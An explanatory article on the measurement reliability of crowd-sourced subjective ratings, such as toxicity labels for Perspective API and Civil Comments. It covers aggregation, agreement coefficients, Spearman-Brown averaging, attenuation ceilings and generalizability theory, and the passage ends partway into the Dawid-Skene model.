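# Measurement reliability of crowd-labelled subjective ratings used to train classifiers

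## How people's ratings become a classifier's scores

Websites, researchers and AI companies use classifiers to sort text by subjective qualities, such as whether a comment is toxic or hateful, what emotion a message expresses, or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories, often by giving each item a score between 0 and 1. It learns to do this from examples that people, called raters, have already judged. Many raters are crowd workers, who do small tasks for pay on an online platform. Two careful raters can judge the same comment differently, so the classifier's score may not measure anything stable.

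The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to score comments for toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, and report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw will end the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw built the classifier using a common process, though, and published more about that process than most companies do about theirs.

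### One comment, from definition to score

Take an invented comment under a news article about a city budget: "Only a fool would believe the mayor on this."

The first step is to write a definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. This definition combines a quality of the comment with its likely effect on readers.

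Raters then answer a question by choosing from a set of options. In Civil Comments, a large public archive of comments from news sites, crowd raters chose between four answers, which Yue (2026) reproduces in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. "Very toxic" means a very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comment that is very likely to make you leave. "Toxic" means a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is somewhat likely to make you leave. The other two answers are "hard to say" and "not toxic". These options measure something slightly different from Perspective's definition, which concerns "someone" leaving rather than the rater. Hartmann and colleagues describe a bigger gap in the labels that trained Perspective. The public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while the scheme for raters accepted either. A rater who finds the mayor comment rude but would stay and argue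 should call it toxic under the scheme and not toxic under the definition.

Raters in Civil Comments saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to. About two thirds of the comments in Yue's sample had exactly four raters. The mayor comment, for example, might get one "very toxic", one "toxic", one "hard to say" and one "not toxic".

Aggregation combines the four answers into one label. Yue follows a common rule and labels a comment toxic when at least half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic". The mayor comment just meets this threshold, with two of its four raters, and is among the 7.6% of about 1.25 million comments labelled toxic. "Hard to say" counts as a vote against that label, so the comment would not have been labelled toxic if one of those two raters had chosen "hard to say" instead.

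An alternative to the majority label is to keep the share of raters who chose each answer. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) tried both in *Ex Machina*, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten raters had judged whether each comment contained a personal attack. If seven of ten say yes, the majority label is (0, 1) and the share label is (0.3, 0.7), where the first number is the weight on "not an attack" and the second is the weight on "attack".

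Training then adjusts the model until its predictions sit as close as possible to the labels. Wulczyn and colleagues measured closeness by cross-entropy,

$$H(y,\hat{y}) = -\sum_i y_i \log \hat{y}_i$$

where $y$ is the label and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. For the label (0.3, 0.7) this quantity is smallest when the model predicts exactly 0.7. For (0, 1) it keeps shrinking as the prediction approaches 1. So the two kinds of label teach the model different things: a model trained on shares predicts what fraction of raters would call a comment an attack, and a model trained on majorities predicts how probable it is that most of them would.

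Suppose 70% of all possible raters would call a comment an attack. A model that perfectly predicts the share of raters who would do so gives it 0.70. Ten raters drawn at random will produce a majority of six or more about 85% of the time, so a model that perfectly predicts the chance of a majority gives it 0.85. For a comment that 30% would call an attack, the scores are 0.30 and 0.05, each correct for what its model predicts.

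Finally, the classifier scores comments that no rater has seen, which is its purpose. Wulczyn and colleagues had raters label 115,737 comments and then ran their classifier on 63 million. Perspective's score is harder to interpret than theirs. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it corresponds neither to how common or severe toxicity is nor to how far raters agree, and Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of comments. Researchers mostly applied a threshold to the score, such as 0.7, and often did not report which one they used. At 0.7, a comment that scores 0.69 is labelled clean and one that scores 0.71 is labelled toxic.

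### Construct, reliability and validity

Toxicity is what social scientists call a construct, a property that people want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' vocabulary for constructs to the study of fairness in computer systems, and later writers on labelling mostly follow it. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated, and validity is how well it captures the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, separates the two by type of error. Random error, which varies from one attempt to the next, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which shifts every attempt in the same direction, reduces validity.

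Labelling teams mostly check whether their raters agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, accept agreement as one sign of reliability but not as proof of validity, because raters can all misread a concept in the same way. Suppose the mayor comment was a reply to a man who had just called himself a fool for trusting the mayor. The reply is a joke between two people on the same side, and nobody leaves the conversation. The four raters see only the reply, notice the word "fool", and all choose "toxic". They agree perfectly, and four new raters would probably choose the same label, but it is wrong by the definition.

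Raters' beliefs can also affect their labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Raters who share such beliefs could agree closely on toxicity labels that partly reflect dialect.

The definition of a toxic comment also includes a prediction that it will make people leave the conversation, and agreement among raters does not show that this prediction is correct. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This result does not refute the definition, because time spent on a feed is not the same as staying in one conversation.

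Choosing a question's wording for high agreement between raters can make the ratings less valid. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement. This is a sensible way to find a clear question, but not a valid one. Raters would probably have agreed even more about whether a comment contains a swear word, but that question would have measured something else.

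### What a stable quantity would require

A toxicity score measures a stable quantity if it stays the same under four kinds of change, within an error small enough for the purpose.

1. Other raters. Four new people from the same pool should produce the same label as the first four. With so few, they often won't. If 40% of the pool would call the mayor comment toxic, four raters drawn at random will still label it toxic 52% of the time under the at-least-half rule. In Civil Comments, Yue found that a rater picked at random flagged only about 60% of the comments that most of the comment's other raters called toxic.

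2. Other occasions. The same people should give the same answers next month. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, point out that raters' beliefs change, so that a changed answer need not be a slip. Few researchers look. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics, of which 56 reported checking raters against their own earlier answers. The classifier can drift too. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, and when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later one, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

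3. Other forms of the question. The score should survive a change of wording, of response options, or of how much of the conversation the rater sees, as long as the construct is meant to be the same.

4. Other populations. People of another social group or country should arrive at the same score. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, gave the same comments to three pools of American raters: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and people who identify as neither. Many of the comments mentioned these groups, and the raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled them.

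A score can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Hiring more raters from the same pool reduces the effect of chance differences between raters but not of differences between populations, so even ten thousand raters from one group give a very precise estimate only for that group. A score that passed all four tests could still be invalid if people everywhere shared the same mistaken idea of what drives readers away.

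### Five sources of labelling problems

When raters disagree about a comment, or a label looks wrong, the right remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues sort the causes into five categories, based on a review of 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and interviews with ten researchers in North America who had worked on labelling teams. This method produces a classification of causes but no estimate of how often each one occurs.

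Error means that a rater did not follow the instructions. For example, a tired rater might see the word "fool" and click "toxic" without reading the rest of the comment. The remedy is to give the rater feedback or retraining, and to remove them if that fails. Wulczyn and colleagues tested their raters on comments with known answers and removed those who scored below 70%, about 2% of the total.

Ambiguity is a gap in the instructions. For example, the guidelines may not specify whether an insult counts if its target is a vague group, such as people who believe the mayor. Even an attentive rater then has to guess, and retraining won't help until someone writes a rule to teach.

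An impossible item lacks information that raters need to judge it. No guideline will help them decide whether the mayor comment is a joke between friends if they cannot see the comment it replies to. The team can show them that earlier comment or discard the item.

A rating is subjective when it depends on the rater's own values, beliefs or assumptions. Two raters may both have read the whole thread and understood the rules, but still disagree about whether the word "fool" is rude or just how people talk about politics. Even tasks that sound factual, such as judging the skin tone of a person in a photograph, can be subjective.

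Identity, the last of the five, covers labels that are unusable because of who gave them. Harvey and colleagues give the example of an AI system answering when the team wanted human preferences. Its answers may look sensible, and it might pass every test question, so the team has to screen for who is answering rather than for accuracy.

Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions and a finer set of categories for both ambiguity and subjectivity. Treating the two problems alike seems hasty. If the guidelines don't cover a case, a new rule fills the gap. But if raters disagree about manners, a rule that every use of "fool" counts as toxic raises reliability by replacing their judgement with the rule-writer's, so the label records one person's idea of toxicity.

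Telling the causes of disagreement apart takes extra data. Harvey and colleagues suggest asking raters the same question twice, to separate ambiguity from subjectivity, and adding a "cannot be judged" answer, to catch impossible items. Managers who don't look for the cause tend to assume rater error. When disagreement was widespread, some have rejected raters' work and refused to pay for it, which is unfair to the raters and doesn't fix a badly written guideline.

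### Noise or variation

Raters may split two against two over the mayor comment even when the guidelines are clear, the thread is visible, and they are paying attention. Researchers interpret such a split in two ways.

On the noise view, the comment has one true value, and each rating is that value plus error. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so combining enough ratings recovers the true value. Majority voting and discarding items on which raters disagree both rest on this idea. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, called aggregation then the most widely used way to deal with disagreement.

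Plank argues, by contrast, that much of the disagreement is information that no single value can represent. Plank uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, which can arise when an item is ambiguous, a rater is unsure, people really do disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank avoids calling all of this "disagreement" because the word implies that the answers cannot all be correct. The examples extend beyond toxicity to tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, where at least 20% of the items in one study Plank cites showed plausible variation.

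Hardly anyone treats every split vote as noise, or every one as a real difference of opinion. Plank classes slips of attention as errors, separate from real disagreement. Zhang and colleagues divide disagreement into a part that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and a part that doesn't. Researchers dispute how large the second part is, and on which items. Asking raters the same question again provides direct evidence. If raters contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is probably noise. If each rater is consistent and the split follows background or belief, adding raters will not remove it.

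If the raters' disagreement is noise, the mayor comment's score of 0.5 is a poor estimate, and asking more people would improve it. If the disagreement reflects real variation among raters, the score may already be close to right, since about half of these raters find the comment toxic, and it describes the comment and the raters together.

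## Statistical theory of agreement and averaging

The Spearman-Brown formula uses a measure of how well single raters agree to predict how much more reliable a noisy score becomes as more people rate the item. Psychologists developed the formula and the measure during the twentieth century, mostly for mental tests and diagnoses, and labelling teams now use them with few changes.

### Agreement beyond chance

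The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two raters label alike. This measure is misleading when one label is rare. In a handbook chapter, Artstein gives the example of a text with about 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which are in passages that rename a gene. Two raters who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

A chance-corrected coefficient takes out the agreement that luck would produce. Call the observed agreement $A_o$, and let $A_e$ be the agreement to expect from two raters who label without looking at the items. Raters can gain at most $1-A_e$ over chance, and these raters gained $A_o-A_e$. The coefficient is the gain divided by the largest possible gain:

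$$\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e} = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The right-hand side expresses the same quantity in terms of disagreement, with $D_o=1-A_o$ and $D_e=1-A_e$. This quantity is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Agreement coefficients differ in how they model raters who label by chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) compare three of these models on one set of data, in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One rater finds 30 statements, the other finds 40, and they agree on 70 utterances. For S, raters labelling by chance would pick each label half the time, so the expected agreement $A_e$ is 0.50 and S is 0.40. For Scott's pi, both would use the pooled rate of 35% statements, so $A_e$ is $0.35^2+0.65^2=0.545$ and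 pi is 0.34. For Cohen's kappa, each would use their own rate, so $A_e$ is $0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.6=0.54$ and kappa is 0.35.

Pi and kappa are close here, but they differ more when one rater is much more severe than the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes two cases in which raters agree on 60 of 100 items. When each rater says yes to 60 items, kappa is 0.17. When one says yes to 60 and the other to 30, kappa rises to 0.26, although the raters now differ more in how often they say yes. Kappa rises because unequal rates lower the agreement expected by chance, while the observed agreement stays at 60%. Pi, which uses the pooled rate, would be only 0.19 in the second case.

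Artstein and Poesio argue that it is reasonable for Cohen's kappa to be higher, at the same observed agreement, when raters differ in how often they use each label. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both say "buy", their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. But a team that wants to know whether new raters would reproduce its labels should count differences in severity as failures to reproduce them, and for that purpose Artstein and Poesio recommend calculating chance agreement from pooled label rates. Crowd labelling nearly always calls for this approach, because the workers who label the test sample are seldom the ones who label everything else. Fleiss' kappa, the usual coefficient for many raters, pools the rates and, despite its name, extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa.

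Krippendorff's alpha also pools the ratings, and it works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives its general form as $\alpha = 1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings from anywhere in the dataset. The analyst chooses the distance. For unordered labels, it is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't, which makes alpha almost the same as Scott's pi. For two raters, alpha also differs slightly from Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these measures, equates them. On the utterance data, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.348, and the gap grows with the difference in severity between the raters.

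The choice of distance can change alpha for the same ratings, and the right choice is not obvious for some scales. In Civil Comments, "very toxic" is presumably closer to "toxic" than to "not toxic". But "hard to say" could be the midpoint between "toxic" and "not toxic", or it could have no position on the scale because the rater is declining to use it.

For numerical ratings the natural distance is the squared difference, and alpha then becomes one minus the variance of ratings within items divided by their total variance. That brings it close to the intraclass correlation (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use for numerical scores. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* derives the ICC from a model in which each rating is an overall mean, plus an amount for the item, plus an amount for the rater, plus noise. The ICC is the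 item's share of the variance:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

This is the agreement form. The consistency form leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$, so it ignores constant differences in severity between raters. Suppose one rater scores four comments 1, 2, 3 and 4 for toxicity, and another scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The consistency ICC is 1, because the raters put the comments in the same order with the same gaps. The agreement ICC is 0.45. The choice between them depends on how the scores will be used, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out for ratings of attractiveness. Both raters' scores identify the same comment as the most toxic. But if a website removes every comment that scores 4 or more, it removes one comment using the first rater's scores and three using the second's.

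Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing the consistency and agreement forms of the ICC as well as the simpler one-way ICC, which treats all raters as interchangeable. If the three values are nearly equal, the raters have no systematic differences in level. If consistency is well above agreement, the raters do differ systematically in level, and the one-way value is misleading.

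| Coefficient | Raters | Scale | Constant difference in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two people throughout | Unordered labels, or ordered ones with weights | Partly discounted as chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, interchangeable | Any scale with a distance between answers | Counts as disagreement |
| ICC, agreement form | A random sample from a larger pool | Numbers with equal steps | Counts as disagreement |
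| ICC, consistency form | A fixed panel | Numbers with equal steps | Ignored |

### The kappa paradox

When two raters agree on 90 of 100 comments, their kappa can vary widely, depending on how many comments they flag as toxic and how many of those flags coincide. The last row of the table gives AC1, a coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet designed to be less sensitive to rare labels.

| | Each flags 10 | Each flags 50 | Each flags 5, none in common |
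|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first rater flags | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater flags | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 85 | 45 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

If two raters each flag 10% of comments at random, they will both flag 1% and both pass 81%, so chance agreement is 0.82. If their observed agreement is 0.90, kappa is $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.44$. If each rater flags half the comments instead, chance agreement is 0.50, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of $(0.90-0.50)/(1-0.50)=0.80$. Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this in 1990, and statisticians have since called the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

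Artstein and Poesio show why the low value is justified. Let $\delta$ be the share of comments that both raters flag, and $\varepsilon$ the further share that each flags alone. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-(\delta+\varepsilon)}$$

The first fraction is the chance that a comment flagged by one rater was also flagged by the other. The second is small when flags are rare. In the column where each rater flags 10 comments, the first fraction is 5/10 and the second is 5/90, so the difference is again 0.44. When a label is rare, kappa is therefore roughly the rate of agreement on that label, and in this example each rater flagged only half of the comments the other flagged. The 85 comments that both raters passed are little evidence of reliability, because two people who passed nearly everything without reading it would have agreed on them too.

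AC1 is high because it models chance agreement differently. If each rater flags a share $p$, AC1 sets chance agreement at $2p(1-p)$, which shrinks as flags become rarer, while kappa's grows. In the right-hand column, the two raters never flag the same comment as toxic, yet AC1 is 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala include this case and the one with 10 flags among their 14. They prefer the B-statistic, which is 0.90 in this case and 0.88 in the one with 10 flags. They consider it a merit that these values stay close to the observed agreement, but it seems to me a defect when the classifier's purpose is to find the rare comments.

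*Gold vs. Translation (2026)*, a study of translated test questions for language models, reports such a gap in real data. Pairs of raters agreed on a binary label 89% of the time, and AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Either coefficient alone would mislead a reader. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for the positive and negative labels, which is clearer. For the raters who each flag 10 comments, agreement is 0.50 for "toxic" and 0.94 for "not toxic".

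### The Landis and Koch cut-offs

Many researchers interpret kappa using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these labels to discuss one worked example, in which two neurologists, in Winnipeg and New Orleans, sorted patient records by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", but researchers still use the scale without that caution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong, without mentioning base rates.

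The base-rate example shows a problem with any such scale. Ten disagreements in 100 comments count as "moderate" agreement if the raters flag 10 comments each and "substantial" if they flag 50 each. The grade can change even when the raters' accuracy does not. Suppose two raters each recognise 95% of toxic comments and pass 95% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 90.5% of comments however many are toxic, but their kappa is 0.81 ("almost perfect") in a collection that is half toxic and 0.45 ("moderate") in one that is 5% toxic. A team could therefore move from "moderate" to "almost perfect" by adding toxic comments to its sample, without changing the raters or their instructions.

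Thresholds for acceptable agreement differ between fields. Computational linguists mostly adopted a rule from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis that agreement values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 a low standard. Artstein and Poesio surveyed a decade of practice and described choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art".

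A strict reliability cutoff would exclude most subjective data. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, put typical coefficients at 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity and 0.3 to 0.5 for user satisfaction and preferences, and report that more than 80% of the values in a large study of emotions in faces fell below 0.6. They propose judging a coefficient against a replication of the same labelling task rather than a universal scale.

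An agreement coefficient also does not indicate whether the disagreement will hurt a classifier. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, who trained models on labels with different kinds of disagreement. Models learned well from labels with many random errors, because such errors contain no pattern to learn, but did worse with fairly consistent labels whose disagreements followed a pattern. Labels with low kappa from careless clicking can therefore harm training less than labels with higher kappa and a consistent bias. Artstein and Poesio accept the result but still think agreement is needed, since a model can also learn a meaningless pattern.

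### True values and the gain from averaging

Averaging rests on what psychologists call the classical model:

$$Y = T + e$$

A rating $Y$ is a true value $T$ plus an error $e$ that averages zero and is unrelated to $T$. The word "true" is misleading. In this model $T$ is by definition the average rating that the item would get from everyone in the pool, so a pool of people who all misread the instructions has true values as well. Reliability is the true values' share of the variance:

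$$\rho_1 = \frac{\operatorname{var} T}{\operatorname{var} T+\operatorname{var} e}$$

Reliability is the ratio of true variance to total variance, so it depends on the items as well as the raters, much as kappa does. If the error variance is 0.70 and the comments' true values have a variance of 0.30, the reliability of one rater is 0.30. If the same raters label comments with twice the true variance, it rises to 0.46.

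Now average $k$ raters. The true value is the same in each rating, so its variance stays as it was. The errors are independent and partly cancel, which leaves an error variance of $\operatorname{var} e/k$. Putting this into the ratio gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\operatorname{var} T}{\operatorname{var} T+\operatorname{var} e/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

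In the figures from Wong and colleagues, a single-rater reliability of 0.30 is typical for toxicity. Averaging three raters raises the reliability to 0.56, five to 0.68 and ten to 0.81. The gains shrink quickly, so reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters and reaching 0.95 takes 45. With four raters, the usual number in Civil Comments, the reliability of the mean would be 0.63.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula against new data. They used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs used to test whether a program can tell how similar two words are. In the original, 13 people rated every pair from 1 to 10, and nearly everyone who uses the dataset uses only the mean. Wong and Paritosh had crowd workers repeat the rating task twice, with 13 ratings per pair each time. They then drew some number of ratings per pair from each replication, averaged them, and computed Krippendorff's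 alpha between the two sets of means. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13.

The Spearman–Brown formula is very accurate here, predicting 0.946 from the single-rater figure. Wong and Paritosh also applied it to just two ratings per pair from one replication, and its predictions still followed the observed curve up to 13 ratings. The original ratings show the same rise, from 0.590 for one rater to 0.950 for the mean.

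Both replications used the same instructions and the same crowdsourcing platform. They show that the mean rating from 13 such workers will be close to the mean from 13 similar workers, but another population might give different means. The formula applies only to means. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, which is a problem for the many toxicity datasets that use them. A team can still measure the reliability of its majority labels directly by having two separate groups of raters label the same items.

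### The ceiling on a model's score

Unreliable labels also limit how well a classifier can appear to do. Suppose a model's prediction is $M$ and the label is $Y=T+e$. The error in the label comes from whichever raters happened to judge the comment, so it should have no correlation with the model's prediction. The covariance between $M$ and $Y$ is then the same as between $M$ and $T$, but $Y$ has a larger spread than $T$, and the correlation shrinks:

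$$r_{MY} = r_{MT}\sqrt{\rho_Y}$$

where $\rho_Y$ is the reliability of the label. Spearman published the general version in 1904, as a correction for what he called attenuation. It divides the observed correlation of two measurements by the square root of both their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}}$$

No correlation exceeds 1, so a model's correlation with its labels cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$, except by chance in a small sample. In the toxicity example, the mean of five raters has a reliability of 0.682, so the ceiling is about 0.83. A model that reaches 0.80 against those labels correlates at about 0.97 with the pool's true mean, and further work on it could barely raise its correlation with the labels.

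Agreement between two raters is much lower than this ceiling, but people often confuse the two. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this mistake in well-known papers and university lectures, and ran simulations to refute it. In the simplest, two simulated raters label items by the same rule but with a lot of randomness. A model learns from 1,000 of their labels, and then the model and both raters label 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

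The attenuation formula explains how a model can correlate better with a rater than another rater does. Two raters with a reliability of 0.30 correlate at 0.30 with each other, because both sets of ratings contain noise. A perfect model's predictions contain none, so they can correlate with one rater's scores at $\sqrt{0.30}$, or about 0.55. Richie and colleagues also varied how much information the model had. When it lacked information that the raters used, it could agree with them less than they agreed with each other. Matching the human level of agreement therefore does not show that a model has finished learning the task.

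The correction assumes that the errors are independent. This assumption can fail, for example, when the same few people label both the training and the test data. The model can then learn those raters' quirks, and its correlation with the test labels may be higher than it could reach with labels from new raters.

### Splitting the error into its sources

The classical model puts everything that is not the true value into one error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in full in 1972, divides that term by source. For comments that several raters judge on several occasions, the variance of a rating has seven parts:

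$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_r+\sigma^2_o+\sigma^2_{ir}+\sigma^2_{io}+\sigma^2_{ro}+\sigma^2_{iro,e}$$

The letters stand for item, rater and occasion. The item part, $\sigma^2_i$, is what a toxicity score should capture. The rater part reflects differences in severity between raters, and the occasion part would appear if everyone became stricter in an election month. The combined letters mark interactions. Item-by-rater variance, $\sigma^2_{ir}$, arises when a generally lenient rater takes particular offence at the word "fool". Item-by-occasion variance arises when the mayor comment reads differently after the mayor's arrest, and rater-by-occasion variance when one person has a bad day and rates everything more harshly. The last part combines the three-way interaction with residual error.

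A researcher first estimates the parts and then works out the reliability of other designs, say five raters on two occasions. Each part shrinks according to the number of conditions that the design averages over. If only the order of the comments matters, the error consists of the parts that involve the item:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{ir}}{n_r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{io}}{n_o}+\frac{\sigma^2_{iro,e}}{n_r n_o}$$

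and the generalizability coefficient is $\sigma^2_i/(\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_\delta)$. If the level matters too, as it does with a cut-off at 0.7, the error also includes $\sigma^2_r/n_r$, $\sigma^2_o/n_o$ and $\sigma^2_{ro}/(n_r n_o)$. The formula makes one limit of crowd labelling plain. A project that collects all its ratings in the same week has $n_o=1$, and hiring more raters does nothing to the item-by-occasion term.

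Most labelling projects cannot estimate these parts, because each rater judges each item only once. A rating is then the overall mean plus an item effect, a rater effect, and a remainder that contains both the item-by-rater interaction and random error. Each pair of item and rater has only one remainder, so the interaction cannot be separated from the error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient (2026)* crossed patients with models, prompt templates, answer formats and views of the material, and estimated 31 effects. It had only one observation per combination, so the highest-order interaction was still mixed with error.

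Two hypothetical pools of raters have the same single-rater reliability of 0.30. In the first, the other 0.70 of the variance comes from carelessness. In the second, it comes from settled opinion, and every rater would give the same answer to the same comment next month. One round of labelling would give both pools the same kappa, alpha and ICC, and the same Spearman–Brown prediction for ten raters.

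Having the same raters label the items again distinguishes the careless pool from the opinionated one. A rater's new answers correlate with their old ones at 0.30 in the careless pool, the same as with another rater's answers, and at 1 in the opinionated pool. If the correlation for real raters were 0.65, half of the variance they do not share would be stable opinion and half would be noise, provided they were not remembering their earlier answers. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) argue for collecting repeat ratings for this reason in *Consistency is Key*.

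When different people judge each item on a crowd platform and nobody judges many, even rater severity becomes part of the residual error. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* addresses the same problem in medical training, where each student is rated by a different set of supervisors. A low mark might reflect a weak student or a strict supervisor, and this design cannot separate the two. If raters overlap enough across items, models with a term for each rater can at least estimate severity.

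### Whether enough raters cure low agreement

Single raters agree poorly about toxicity, but teams train classifiers on aggregated labels, whose reliability can be high. Wong and Paritosh make this optimistic argument well. They think researchers who report only single-rater agreement understate the quality of their data, and they hope reporting k-rater reliability will lessen the stigma on datasets about emotion or toxicity.

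The argument is arithmetically sound even for an opinionated pool, because a mean over many raters estimates the pool's average opinion whether people differ through carelessness or conviction. The mean can be far more reliable than a single rating. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items, and the ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the mean. Anyone who read only the second figure would think the raters agreed closely with one another.

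No amount of averaging will produce a reliable ranking if the people or items being ranked do not differ consistently on the rated quality. *What Do Digital Traces Predict? (2026)*, a study of how students judge online information, projects how many tasks each student would have to complete for a generalizability coefficient of 0.70. The projection is four tasks for two of the rated qualities and about 22 for a third, but the data do not establish that students differ on the third quality in any general way, so even 22 may not be enough. According to the study, its projections may also be too optimistic if a rater's particular reaction to a student persists from task to task, because averaging over tasks would not remove it. Similarly, if a company has the same four moderators label everything, repeating the labelling will reduce their random errors but not the effect of their personal opinions.

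Bias that raters share is a more serious obstacle than low agreement. Unofficial Google Data Science compares it to a bathroom scale that is five pounds off, where averaging many weighings doesn't remove the error. A constant error like this would not change the ranking of comments. Shared bias in toxicity ratings is often worse because it varies with the comment, for example when many raters perceive rudeness in a dialect they don't speak.

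Suppose that, of the 0.30 of stable variance between comments, 0.20 is real toxicity and 0.10 is a shared reaction to dialect that is unrelated to toxicity. The reliability is still 0.30 for one rater and 0.81 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of raters grows. The correlation between the mean rating and real toxicity rises from 0.45 with one rater to 0.74 with ten, but it cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.20/0.30}$, or 0.82. Averaging more ratings estimates the sum of the two components more precisely but cannot separate them. No agreement coefficient would reveal the problem, because the classical model counts the shared reaction as part of the true value.

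A repeatable mean may also not match any individual rating. Suppose 100 people rate two comments from 1 to 7. Everyone gives the first comment a 4, while half give the second a 1 and half give it a 7. Both comments have a mean of 4, so a classifier trained on the means gets the same target for both. If another 100 people from the same pool rated the second comment, their mean would fall between 3.4 and 4.6 about 95% of the time, so the mean is fairly stable even though no rater chose 4. Plank's objection to a single true value applies here.

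Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both the single-rater figure, which describes the labelling process, and the k-rater figure, which describes the finished label. This is good advice because it would expose a gap like the one between 0.31 and 0.99. For a disputed comment, readers would also need to know who the raters were. If four fifths of the pool had come from the group that answers 7, the second comment's mean would have been 5.8, and slightly more repeatable than the mean of 4.

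## Models that separate the item from the rater

A mean or a majority vote gives every rater the same weight, so a comment's label depends on who judged it. Statistical models can also estimate traits of each rater, such as how often they err or how readily they apply a label, and adjust the comment's label accordingly. The models differ mainly in how they account for a rater who disagrees with the others.

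### True classes and error tables

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where several doctors may take the same history and record different answers. Their model assumes that every item has one true class, which nobody observes. It gives each rater a table of error rates, with the probability of each answer for each true class. For toxicity, the table shows how often the rater labels toxic comments "toxic" and how often they give non-toxic comments the same label.

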